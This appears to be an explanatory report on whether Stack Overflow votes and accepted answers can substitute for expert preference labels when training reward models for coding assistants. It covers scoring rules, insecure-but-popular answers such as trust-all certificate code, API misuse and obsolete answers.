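# Can votes and accepted answers from public coding communities replace expert preference labels in training coding assistants?

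## How a vote becomes a training label

A coding assistant is a language model that writes, explains and repairs code in response to requests in ordinary language. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and code. This gives it broad knowledge of programming but only a weak tendency to produce good answers over bad ones, because the training text contains plenty of both. Later stages of training strengthen that tendency. One common method runs the model's code and rewards the model when the code passes tests. In another, someone compares two answers to a request and judges which is better, and developers train the model to favor that kind of answer.

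Skilled programmers will make such comparisons for pay, and volunteers already do something similar for free on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where readers vote on each other's answers. A community signal is any public mark of approval that volunteers leave on code or answers, such as one of these votes or a star on a code repository. If community signals could replace paid judgments, far more training labels would be available at almost no cost.

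AI developers already use Stack Overflow's text heavily. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) note in *Good Question!* that Stack Exchange, whose largest site is Stack Overflow, contributes about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used training corpus. In an October 2026 post reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community wrote that the site's human-validated content helps to train and improve AI models. A model can learn from the text what answers look like, but only the votes and acceptance marks indicate which answers people preferred.

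### Preference pairs and reward models

This kind of training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose the prompt asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order of the items. One response converts the list to a set, which removes the duplicates but may change the order. The other builds a dictionary from the items, which removes the duplicates and keeps the order. Marking the second response as chosen and the first as rejected creates one preference pair.

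Developers do not usually train the assistant on these pairs directly. They first train a reward model, also called a preference model, whose job is to read a prompt and a response and give the response a score. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it produces a single number where it used to produce text. Writing r(A) for the score of response A, the standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is

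P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it, and no particular score means "correct".

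Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the pairs, which pushes the scores toward agreement with the labels. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

A label in this scheme records which response won, but not by how much or why. A rejected program that crashes gets the same label as one that merely has ugly variable names. The reward model has to learn the reasons from patterns across many pairs, and it will learn any pattern that helps predict the winner, including ones that nobody intended.

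Developers then use the finished reward model in one of two ways, both described in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A second term in the objective penalises the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the assistant's parameters unchanged. The assistant writes N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods optimise the score, so if the reward model overrates confident explanations of code that does not work, the user will get more of them.

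### Expert preference labels

An expert preference label records which of two responses a skilled programmer, usually paid and working under instructions, judged better. The collection procedure is roughly the one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), where a person sees two responses from a general assistant and picks the more helpful and honest one. For code, the instructions may also tell the expert to run both programs, or explain how to weigh a correct but clumsy answer against an elegant one with a bug.

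Labeling preference pairs by hand is slow. Askell and colleagues write that fine-tuning sets usually contain thousands to tens of thousands of preference pairs, while sets drawn from public sites contain millions. They extracted 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, and Wang and colleagues later extracted about 15 million. Even with a generous estimate for the size of a fine-tuning set, the public sets are about a hundred times larger.

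Community votes and expert labels also differ in how they are collected. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, distinguish judgments that a researcher elicits from judgments that a researcher finds. A researcher who elicits a judgment picks the two responses, picks the judge and defines "better", but one who finds a judgment controls none of these. Nobody told Stack Overflow voters to check for security holes or to read every answer before voting on one. However, the person who asked the question has a broken program and will often know whether the answer fixed it, while a hired expert who has only the posted question may have no way to find out.

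### Who votes and who accepts on Stack Overflow

A registered user posts a question, and other users post answers. The asker can then give one answer the acceptance mark, a tick that means the answer completely solved the problem, according to *RAG-Reflect* (2026). Other users can vote each answer up or down. The site displays upvotes minus downvotes as the answer's score, which reflects the community's view of the answer's usefulness and quality, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). This report calls that score "net votes" to distinguish it from the scores a reward model gives.

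Spangher and colleagues classify both the acceptance mark and a project maintainer's decision to merge a change as gatekeeper verdicts, because in each case one decision-maker accepts or rejects the text. They put net votes in a separate class of aggregated community votes.

Upvotes also earn a post's author reputation points, ten for each upvote on a question, and these points unlock privileges such as editing other people's posts. For most of the site's history, voting was one of those privileges, requiring 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down (Stack Overflow, 2025). In autumn 2025, the company opened voting to everyone through "free votes", which new users can cast before they have earned the points. According to Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), the thresholds had once helped against spam and bad actors but later hindered the aim of a more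 open site.

The change affects datasets built from the site, because nearly all existing votes date from the years when voters first had to earn some reputation, and newer votes come from a wider group. The old thresholds also excluded many askers. In the sample of 22,856 askers that Wachs and colleagues drew in 2022, the median reputation was 15, so at least half could not cast a downvote. They could still accept an answer to their own question. Newcomers therefore often chose the accepted answer, while people with more standing on the site cast the votes.

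Stack Overflow has always presented voting as a filter for quality, and in part for correctness. *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), published by the company, lists among the purposes of voting that good content rises to the top and "wrong or incorrect content" sinks to the bottom. But votes also affect what people see next, because the site ranks posts by them. When Wachs and colleagues gave randomly chosen new questions one or two anonymous upvotes, those questions became more likely to get an answer. Votes therefore influence how much attention a post gets as well as measuring the post itself.

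The kinds of questions allowed on the site have also begun to change recently. Stack Overflow long closed questions that had no single right answer, but in February 2026 it extended an experiment with opinion-based questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). A vote on an answer that recommends one web framework over another can hardly mean that the recommendation is correct in the way a bug fix is.

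Votes and acceptance often point to different answers. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of how people evaluate answers across Stack Exchange, reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's net votes and its acceptance. Stack Overflow gives its Populist badge to the author of a question's highest-scoring answer when that answer has more than double the net votes of the accepted one, and the accepted one has more than 10. Twenty-one people earned the badge in February 2026. The company says such answers sometimes show an alternative approach and sometimes replace an outdated solution. In the second case, the asker and the voters may both have been right, because the asker judged what worked at the time and the votes came in over years.

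### Turning votes into scores

Raw net votes are awkward to learn from because they are unevenly distributed. In a sample of 97,646 Stack Overflow questions, *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) found an average of 9.5 upvotes per answer with a standard deviation of 61.6. A few answers to popular questions collect very large totals, so the typical answer must have well below the average number of upvotes.

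The usual remedy comes from Askell and colleagues, who used pairs from public sites as a cheap first course of training before a small set of paid comparisons. Their rule for an answer with net votes v has three parts:

- If v is zero or more, take log2(1 + v) and round it to a whole number.
- Add 1 if the answer has the acceptance mark.
- If v is negative, the score is −1.

They then draw two differently scored answers to the same question and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. They skip any question whose answers all have the same score.

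Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) adopted the same rule in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, but they always round up, while Askell and colleagues round to the nearest whole number.

For example, a question might have three answers. The asker accepted answer A, which has 3 net votes. Answer B has 40 net votes but was not accepted, and answer C has −2.

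| Answer | Net votes | Accepted | log2(1 + v) | Score, rounding to nearest | Score, rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | yes | 2.00 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B | 40 | no | 5.36 | 5 | 6 |
| C | −2 | no | none | −1 | −1 |

The asker thought A was the best answer, but the voters preferred B. B scores highest under either rounding, so any pair that contains both is labeled "B chosen, A rejected". Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk pair every answer with the top-scoring one for its question, which here gives B over A and B over C, so the answer that solved the asker's problem enters the training data only as a rejected response. Askell and colleagues draw pairs at random, so A may also appear as the chosen answer in a pair with C.

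When the asker accepts an answer, the formula adds 1 to a base-2 logarithm, which is the same as doubling 1 + v. For answer A, which has 3 net votes, acceptance is equivalent to four more. For an answer with 99 net votes, it is equivalent to another hundred. The asker's opinion therefore counts for more votes when the answer is already popular, which seems hard to justify except as a convenience.

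The rounding method can also determine whether a pair of answers gets a label. Suppose that B had fewer votes. With rounding to the nearest whole number, B would tie with A at 5 to 10 net votes and beat it at 11 or more. With rounding up, B would tie at 4 to 7 and win at 8 or more. So at 8, 9 or 10 votes, rounding up produces a label against the asker's choice, while rounding to the nearest whole number produces no label.

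The logarithm never reverses the order of two unaccepted answers, and the reward model is trained only on the order. The logarithm therefore affects only how many votes an acceptance mark is worth and, together with the rounding, which near-ties are discarded. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives every unaccepted answer with 22 to 44 net votes a score of 5, so 40 votes against 30 yields no pair. Three votes against one does yield a pair, with scores of 2 and 1, although two voters could account for the difference. Since most answers have few votes, a good share of the labels probably depend on margins this small.

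Wang and colleagues instead pair two responses whenever their net votes differ and mark the higher-voted one as chosen. They also examine the effect of controlling the margin between the two. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk try a second method without pairs. To correct for the question's age and popularity, they divide each answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, limit outliers, and scale the results to lie between −1 and 1. The reward model then learns to predict that number. This method does not use the acceptance mark, so the asker's choice in the example above would not affect the label.

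### What "reliable" can mean

Whether labels like these are reliable depends on what they are supposed to match, and there are three candidates.

The label matches the facts if the chosen code does what the asker wanted and the rejected code does not, or if the rejected code has a security hole that the chosen code lacks. Functional correctness, meaning whether code does its job, is easier to check than security because a researcher can usually run tests.

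One way to check whether vote-based labels match expert judgment is to show skilled programmers the same pairs of answers and count how often they pick the one with more votes. The result is harder to interpret because experts also disagree with each other. If two experts agree on 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent and equally common, even a perfect label would differ from each of them on about one pair in nine.

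The last possibility is that training on the label produces a better model. A researcher can test this by training two models that differ only in their training labels and comparing them on the same tasks. This is the most expensive check and the closest to what developers want to know.

How well labels agree with an expert's does not determine how good the trained model will be. If a source mislabels 30% of pairs purely at random, an answer that deserves to win 90% of its comparisons would still win 66% of them. A reward model with enough pairs could therefore recover the right order, and the trained model might be fine. But a short, readable answer might build a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed. Voters might prefer it to a longer, safer answer, and so might an expert in a hurry. The label would then match the expert's, and a model trained on many such labels would learn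 to write code that an attacker can exploit.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on increasing numbers of Stack Exchange pairs. As the number of pairs grew, the larger models kept improving on many tests with a definite right answer, such as whether a program was correct. The researchers found no such trend on tests based on the subjective preferences of a limited number of people or AI judges. Someone who ran only the subjective tests would have concluded that adding more votes didn't help.

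*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* describes a different failure. A reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored machine-written answers that drew on relevant evidence lower than irrelevant answers that people had written to related questions. A likelier explanation than mistaken votes is that voters compare only answers to the same question. Almost all of those are on topic, so the model could learn little about relevance even from correct votes.

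## Three answers to the question

Researchers who work with community signals disagree about how far to trust them. Some think votes can largely replace expert preference labels. Others think votes fail to measure the qualities that developers most need an expert to judge. A third group uses community data heavily but never on its own. The positions are easier to compare on a single case, an answer that Java programmers have posted to Stack Overflow many times. It does what the asker wants but also switches off a protection the asker may not know about.

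### An answer that trusts every certificate

A program that opens an encrypted connection to a website must check that it has reached the right site. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017), a study of Stack Overflow posts about Java security, describes how this works. The site's owner sends its details, including its hostname, to a certification authority, which validates them and issues a digitally signed certificate. When a program connects, the server sends this certificate, and the program checks that a trusted authority issued it and that its hostname matches the one requested. If either check fails, the programmer gets an error instead of a connection.

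Programmers often get this error while they are still building the software and don't yet have a certificate from an authority. They can create their own certificate and set the program up to accept it, which takes several steps. Or they can paste in a short block of code that replaces Java's certificate checker with one whose checking method is empty. The empty method never rejects a certificate, so the program accepts all of them, even invalid or expired ones. Programmers call this a "Trust-All Trust Manager", according to *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities* (2014).

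The error goes away and the program works. The traffic is still encrypted, but the program no longer checks who is at the other end. An attacker who can redirect the connection can then carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by presenting any certificate, reading what the program sends, and passing it on to the real server, perhaps altered. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* covers 11 posts about such connections, and in 9 of them the asker accepted an answer that trusted all certificates, allowed all hostnames, or both.

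Some of these askers had a reason, such as one who explained that the code was a quick solution for debugging and would not go into production. The trust-all answer may well be better for that purpose, but the acceptance mark doesn't record what the code was for.

How much voters learn about an answer depends on what they do with it. Running it once shows whether it removes an error, and reading it shows whether it is short and clear. To learn whether it handles unusual inputs, they need to try some. It may take years to learn whether it still works after the libraries it depends on change, and most voters will have moved on by then. Security is even harder to judge, because insecure code can behave just like secure code until someone attacks it. For example, the trust-all code and the careful fix give the same result when they connect to the real server.

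Running the code doesn't reveal the vulnerability, but a programmer who knows Java's security libraries would notice the empty method at once when reading it. Only voters who don't know to look for the vulnerability would miss it, and much of the disagreement is about how many such voters there are and whether the other voters can make up for them.

### Votes can largely replace experts

Wang and colleagues come closest to this view. They start from the shortage of hand-made labels. Votes are plentiful, and a voter, like the asker, may have tried the answer on a real problem.

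The next premise is that errors average out. Suppose each voter picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of 11 voters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Most answers get fewer votes than that, so much of the averaging has to happen across pairs, as the reward model learns what the winning answers have in common. Wang and colleagues found that this works even with thin margins. Reward models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes did about as well as those trained on pairs separated by eleven or more.

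Some errors remain. Reward models are known to give high scores to wrong answers that look good, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses "may stem from insufficient training data". A model trained on little data learns a crude rule, such as that the longer answer wins. Every pair in which the shorter answer won is evidence against that rule, and with enough of those pairs the model has to learn a rule that also explains why shorter answers sometimes win.

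The last premise is that the labels should depend less on "a small number of humans," because Wang and colleagues think nobody understands human preferences well enough to teach them deliberately. At first they assumed the forum data was full of noise, and they used existing reward models to discard pairs that those models ranked differently from the voters. They concluded that this mostly taught the new model to reproduce the old models' rankings. They now argue that apparent contradictions among the votes are real preferences, and that the model should learn what underlies them.

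Someone who holds this view can concede that the trust-all answer wins many of its own comparisons, because those are only a handful of pairs among millions. They would argue that elsewhere on the site, voters have preferred answers that fix a cause to answers that hide a symptom, and that some of those voters knew about security. A small reward model trained on votes might therefore rank the trust-all answer above the careful fix, but the gap should shrink as the model and the number of pairs grow, and the ranking should eventually reverse.

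Wang and colleagues do not endorse the full view. They further fine-tune their vote-trained models on other preference data, and they note that mathematics and coding now have highly accurate rule-based rewards, which makes votes less necessary for code than the argument above suggests.

### Votes cannot replace experts where it matters

The grounds for this view come from security research. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, compared secure and insecure Java answers on Stack Overflow and called the community's feedback "almost useless" for telling them apart. They were worried about developers who copy answers, not about reward models. But a reward model trained on votes learns from the same feedback, so the argument carries over without much strain:

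1. Voters reward what they can observe. Many users voted for the trust-all code, Fischer and colleagues write, mainly because it is simple and gets rid of connection errors.
2. Security often costs something that voters can observe. The careful fix is longer and gives the programmer more to get wrong. If so, votes lean toward the insecure answer, which is worse than having no bearing on security at all.
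3. Voters tend to have the same gap in their knowledge, so their errors do not cancel. If each voter picks the better answer 40% of the time instead of 60%, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.
4. The people who bear the cost are mostly not the people who vote. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Few users of those apps will ever have seen the answers.

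The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can hold even when voters are careful, because an asker may not know what a protection is for. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* describes a similar case in Spring Security, a Java library that by default blocks cross-site request forgery, an attack that tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending requests the user never intended. In 5 of the 12 posts on this feature, the accepted answer was to turn the protection off. One asker happily reported that this had solved the problem, adding "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

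Readers also cannot rely on other users to warn them about insecure code. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets in the 2019 study had 32 copies of code much like the trust-all example. Askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in production, six had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had no warning.

On this view, more votes make matters worse, or at best no better. Suppose the trust-all answer wins 80% of its comparisons with the careful fix. A reward model that fits those comparisons scores it log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. Ten times as many pairs with the same win rate would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't change it. Best-of-N selection can then turn an occasional mistake into the usual result. If an assistant writes the trust-all code in one response out of ten, and the reward model always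 ranks that code first, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses returns it about 81% of the time.

On this view, votes contain information about whether code runs, but developers need experts to judge its other qualities. A large number of votes cannot make up for what the voters did not know.

### Votes are raw material

Askell and colleagues train on votes after ordinary language training and before training on a small set of paid comparisons, a stage they call preference model pretraining. The votes are meant to teach the model the broad differences between good and bad answers cheaply, so that the paid labels can be used for whatever the developers specifically want. The order matters because training on the later labels can override what the model learned from the votes.

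Askell and colleagues suspect that a ranking learned from votes in a middle stage of training often has to be "unlearned" during fine-tuning, because the final task may rank things quite differently. They tested this with made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. When the order used in the middle stage differed enough from the final one, the model learned the final order more slowly than a model that had skipped the middle stage. So a developer who trains on votes before fine-tuning still has to care how good the votes are.

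*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) does more filtering and sorting before training. Its community signal comes from merged changes, which are edits that a project's maintainers have accepted into the code. It keeps changes from reputable projects if nobody later reverted them, uses several language models to confirm that each change has one clear purpose, and sorts the resulting pairs by criterion, with security separate from functional correctness. This separation matters in the certificate case because a single overall label for the trust-all answer combines its convenience with its danger. If the convenience outweighs the danger, the label doesn't record the danger at all.

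Paul and colleagues also explain why they do not simply rely on execution feedback, the training signal that comes from running code. Tests need code that runs by itself, and most real code does not. Tests also mainly check whether the code does its job. Both certificate fixes would pass a test that connects to a properly configured server. A better test would present a bad certificate and require the program to refuse it, but someone has to know enough to write that test.

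If a developer uses a security checker to filter out every pair in which the trust-all answer won, the reward model learns nothing about certificates, and may still favor the trust-all answer because of a general preference for short answers. Reversing those labels instead would teach the model that the careful fix is better, but only if the checker is right.

Supporters of this view would expect a reward model trained on raw votes to prefer the trust-all answer, and a modest number of expert labels about security to reverse that preference. Those labels would also have to generalize. For example, labels about certificates should lower the model's score for an answer that turns off Spring Security's forgery protection, even if no expert labeled such an answer. If experts had to cover each kind of vulnerability separately, most of the savings would disappear.

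### Where the views part

Much depends on whether votes favor secure or insecure answers when a vulnerability is hard to see. If secure answers usually outscored insecure answers to the same question, the second view would lose its main support. If insecure answers usually won, supporters of the first view would have to explain how a model could learn security from labels that favor insecure code. Votes might also be unrelated to security, which would be only partly reassuring because the model would still learn that voters like short, convenient code.

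Researchers can test whether errors shrink as votes accumulate by comparing pairs of answers that a few people voted on with pairs that hundreds voted on. If votes favored the secure answer more often in the heavily voted pairs, that would count against the claim that voters all miss the same things. If they didn't, averaging would not be reducing errors as it should under the first view.

The second and third views both assume that experts would choose the careful fix. They might not, especially in a hurry. If paid programmers picked the trust-all code about as often as voters do, the votes would be no better a guide to security, but there would be little reason to pay for such labels.

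The most direct test would be to train reward models on more and more votes and evaluate each one on pairs with a hidden vulnerability. If the models improved until they matched one trained on expert labels, the second view would be wrong. If they leveled off well short of it, or got worse, the first view would be wrong. Testing the third view would take one more model, trained on votes and then on the same expert labels. If that model did no better than a model trained on only one of the two sources, the other source would have added nothing.

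## Whether votes and acceptance track correctness

Votes should track correctness more easily than any other quality, because a programmer who copies an answer usually finds out within minutes whether it works, at least on their own input. If votes are a poor guide even to correctness, they will be hard to substitute for expert labels on any quality.

Researchers can rarely check an answer just by running it, because most code on the site is not a whole program. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an early draft of a study published in 2018, cites two earlier papers that found most snippets are loose statements a compiler rejects. Such a snippet can still be correct. *From Query to Usable Code* (2016), which checked Python snippets from accepted answers by hand, treats correctness and completeness separately. A snippet that fixes the faulty lines of the asker's program is correct but incomplete,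 because the reader has to combine it with the code in the question. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing answers with rules for how such code should look.

### Misused interfaces

The largest comparison is *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018), which examines how answers use APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of functions through which programs use libraries. Many of these functions have rules for correct use. For example, a Java program that writes to a file through a FileChannel has to close the channel afterwards and handle any write errors. The paper describes two answers that show how to write to a file this way, both accepted and upvoted. One never closes the channel, and the other ignores the errors. Either would probably work for someone who tried it once on a small file, but in a program that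 runs for weeks, unclosed channels can pile up until the program reaches the operating system's limit on open files.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool to find such lapses. It works in four steps:

1. Collect code that calls any of 100 popular Java functions from about 380,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code. Each project must have at least 100 revisions and two contributors.
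2. Strip out unrelated statements and look for sequences of calls and checks that recur across projects, such as writing to a channel and then closing it.
3. Compare the resulting patterns with the official documentation. Of 245 patterns, the documentation confirmed 180.
4. Flag every Stack Overflow post that breaks a confirmed pattern.

The third step is needed because common code is not always correct. Java programs should close a certain kind of file writer in a block that runs even after an error, but only 17% of the GitHub code examined in the early draft did so.

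*Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* (Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tool flagged about 31% of 217,818 posts for possible misuse. Two of the researchers read 400 flagged posts and confirmed that 289 could cause crashes, resource leaks or similar problems if someone pasted the code in unchanged. At that rate of false alarms, about 22% of all posts would contain real misuse that the tool can detect. The tool also misses some misuse, so the true figure could be higher.

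The tool flagged 29% of posts that had an acceptance mark or upvotes and 34% of posts that had neither, according to lecture slides by Pereira (2018) summarising the paper. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accepted or upvoted posts are "not necessarily more reliable". That is a fair warning to someone copying a single answer, but a difference of five percentage points in a sample this large is probably real, and even a small difference has some value for training a reward model.

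The gap may not be stable, though. In the early draft, which used 31,801 posts and patterns from a different collection of GitHub projects, 51% of recognized posts and 50% of the others contained misuse. Among the recognized posts, net votes had no strong correlation with misuse in either direction. The published figures supersede these, but the draft suggests that the size of the gap depends on which posts and patterns the researchers include.

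Some flagged posts may also not be wrong. Reinhardt and colleagues note that many of the unreliable examples are simplified to run on made-up input for illustration. An answerer who knows that a value is present can make the explanation clearer by leaving out the check for a missing value. Voters who wanted to understand the function were right to like that answer. But a coding assistant's user is likely to put the code straight into a program that will eventually encounter missing values.

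### From posts to pairs

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the number that matters most for training is how often the higher-voted of two answers to the same question is the correct one. None of the studies described here measures this. They compare large groups of posts that answer different questions.

The API figures allow a rough estimate. If one recognized post and one unrecognized post are drawn at random, the tool flags both or neither about 57% of the time, and in those cases a label that favors the recognized post gives no information about misuse. The tool flags only the unrecognized post in 24% of draws and only the recognized post in 19%. So when it flags exactly one, the recognized post is the unflagged one about 56% of the time. If false alarms are equally common in both groups, removing them would raise this figure by only about one percentage point.

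A 56% win rate for the clean code is better than chance, and enough to learn from if the errors are random. But in the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a lead of only about 0.24 points. If voters also liked short answers, and brevity added half a point, the reward model would score a short answer that leaves its file open above a longer one that closes it.

Two answers to the same question usually call similar functions, so the real figure could be well above or below 56%. Finding out would not be very expensive, because Spangher and colleagues have already collected 137,994 ranked pairs of Stack Overflow answers. Their tasks compare answers by votes, acceptance, and bounties won (reputation points a user offers for a good answer), but do not test whether the answers work. Someone would have to write tests for a sample of those pairs and keep the pairs in which exactly one answer passes.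 With 1,000 pairs kept, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

Part of the difficulty is that little research assesses the site's code across several kinds of quality and several programming languages, as *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) observes. The API study covers one language and 100 functions.

### Other measures of quality

*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) reports results more favorable to voting. It counts the errors in Stack Overflow snippets and looks for features of a post that predict them. The study interprets its results as a sign that the community pays more attention to better solutions, and also finds that accepted answers tend to have higher scores than other answers.

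Its clearest result, however, is that longer code has more violations. For example, long snippets may throw a "raw" exception, an error message too general for the rest of the program to identify the problem. The violation count is hard to use as a measure of correctness because every added line is another chance to break a rule, even if that line makes the code safer. The API study has the opposite problem. Most of the misuse it finds is something missing, such as a check or a call, so the tool often flags an answer for being too short. The same careful answer could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

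Askers seem to favor long answers. In one dataset in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, against 754 for the others. The accepted answer was the longest one 63% of the time, so a program could match the asker's choice that often by always picking the longest answer, without reading any of them. Some of the extra length may be explanation rather than code, so the result does not show that askers choose code with more violations.

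In the same study, language models ranked the answers and often placed a different answer above the accepted one. Ratings by skilled programmers would be more convincing, because the models may have seen these questions in training and a disagreement between a model and an asker does not show which was right.

### What an acceptance mark records

An acceptance mark shows that one person's problem apparently went away once, on one machine and with one set of inputs. Reinhardt and colleagues give an example in which the accepted answer reads a value from a message in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, and crashes if the value is missing. The asker's messages may always have contained the value, in which case the answer did solve the asker's problem.

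An acceptance mark is still better evidence than an opinion from someone who has only read the code. In a 2019 study of obsolete answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that askers were more likely than other users to report an error from running them. Acceptance is often something like a single passed test, but only the asker knows what that test covered.

Acceptance is much weaker evidence about the answers that were not accepted. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) notes that questions may start to receive answers in around 21 minutes and that askers typically accept one within a day. The accepted answer is often the fastest of several that are good enough, according to earlier research cited in *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019). An asker whose program now works has no reason to try the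 other answers. A preference pair needs a reason to prefer one response and a reason to reject the other, and acceptance mostly supplies only the first. Many pairs built from acceptance probably rank one correct answer above another that was posted later.

It is hard to tell how often the accepted answer differs from the top-voted one. *The Myopia of Crowds* reports a low correlation between net votes and acceptance, but the correlation could be low even if the accepted answer had the most votes on nearly every question, because popular questions attract far more votes than obscure ones. In a large mixed set of answers, an accepted answer to an obscure question may have 2 votes, while a rejected answer to a popular question has 50.

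*Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* found that votes did not influence which answers were accepted. This is consistent with accepted answers having higher scores if askers choose before most votes arrive and voters then follow them. *The Myopia of Crowds* found that users became more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it, although the answer was no better than before. Some of the agreement between votes and acceptance therefore arises because acceptance attracts votes, so combining the two, as the usual scoring rule does, provides less independent evidence than it appears to.

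*The Myopia of Crowds* gives a reason to investigate whether the highest-scoring answer is a better standard than the accepted one when the two differ. Askers are presumably less able than voters to recognize a correct answer, since they had to ask, and they seem to rely more on shortcuts such as an answer's place in the list. The study does not check either kind of answer for correctness.

### Answers that go out of date

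An answer that was correct when people voted for it can become wrong a few years later and still keep its votes. In 2023, for example, version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, removed a function called append that programmers had long used to add rows. If an old answer that uses append has 400 net votes and a newer one that uses the replacement has 12, the usual rule gives them scores of 9 and 4. The preference pair then marks the old answer as chosen, even though its code now fails.

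Reinhardt and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jing Zhou and Robert Walker that suggests how common the problem is. Of 200 accepted posts, 86 used deprecated APIs, which are functions that a library's maintainers advise against using and may later remove. Other users had pointed this out for only 3 of those 86.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked at what happens when someone does point it out. This team, which is not the one behind the API study, searched the site's comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that seemed to be obsolete. A manual check of a sample showed that the method was right about 75% of the time. The researchers then drew 669 answers that really were obsolete and traced what users did next:

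- In 20.5% of cases, someone updated the answer.
- In 6.3% of cases, someone posted a new answer with current information.
- When users did react, they took 118 days on average.

Of the 52,177 answers, 44.1% were accepted. An asker can move the acceptance mark to a better answer at any time, but the researchers found no case of an asker doing so after the comment. Users edited a larger share of accepted answers after the comment (at most 30.7%) than of other answers (24.8%).

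Many of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when they were posted, since users pointed out that 58.4% of them were obsolete within a day. That share may be inflated, because new answers get the most attention and users may not comment when a function disappears five years later. But some readers do catch errors quickly. In one case, an answerer recommended a class for saving C# objects, and three minutes later another user commented that the class was obsolete and named its replacement.

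A dataset built from votes usually loses this kind of correction. In 44.8% of the obsolete cases, the comments contained an updated solution, but the votes belong to the answer above them. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* gives an extreme example, in which a comment pointing out a flaw in an accepted answer has a score of 1,135, about three times the answer's 376. A preference pair made from the answer's net votes would record only that the answer was popular.

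The researchers also ran a check that did not depend on comments. They found 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Of these answers, 10,793 cited an RFC that a newer document had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those 10,793, or 5.7%.

Obsolete answers can still be correct, however. Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8% of the obsolete answers they examined by hand as legacy answers, which still work for people using older software. The main causes of obsolescence were changes in libraries (31.7%) and in programming languages (30.9%). Whether such an answer is correct depends on the user's software version, which the pair usually doesn't include. An expert labeling the same pair today would at least know which version is current.

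Stack Overflow used to show the accepted answer first, whatever its score. In 2021, in response to outdated answers, it began to sort answers by votes alone. Stack Exchange said in its announcement that users had been asking for this since 2013, and that research in its Outdated Answers project had shown the change was safe. It then asked its other sites whether they wanted the same. In *Do we want to unpin the accepted answer from the top?*, a discussion on the network's video game site, one user reviewed the affected questions and thought that top-voted answers tended to be more accurate, broader or more current than accepted answers with fewer votes.

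The change helps when voters already favor a better answer. It helps less when a good answer is recent, because older answers have had longer to collect votes. Spangher and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the data that they must control for, since earlier answers gain both votes and acceptance simply by being earlier. The change also means that votes from before and after 2021 come from differently ordered pages, which matters to anyone who pools them.

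### Fewer questions, fewer new labels

New votes could in principle correct old ones, but the site now has little new activity. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives monthly counts from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
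| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

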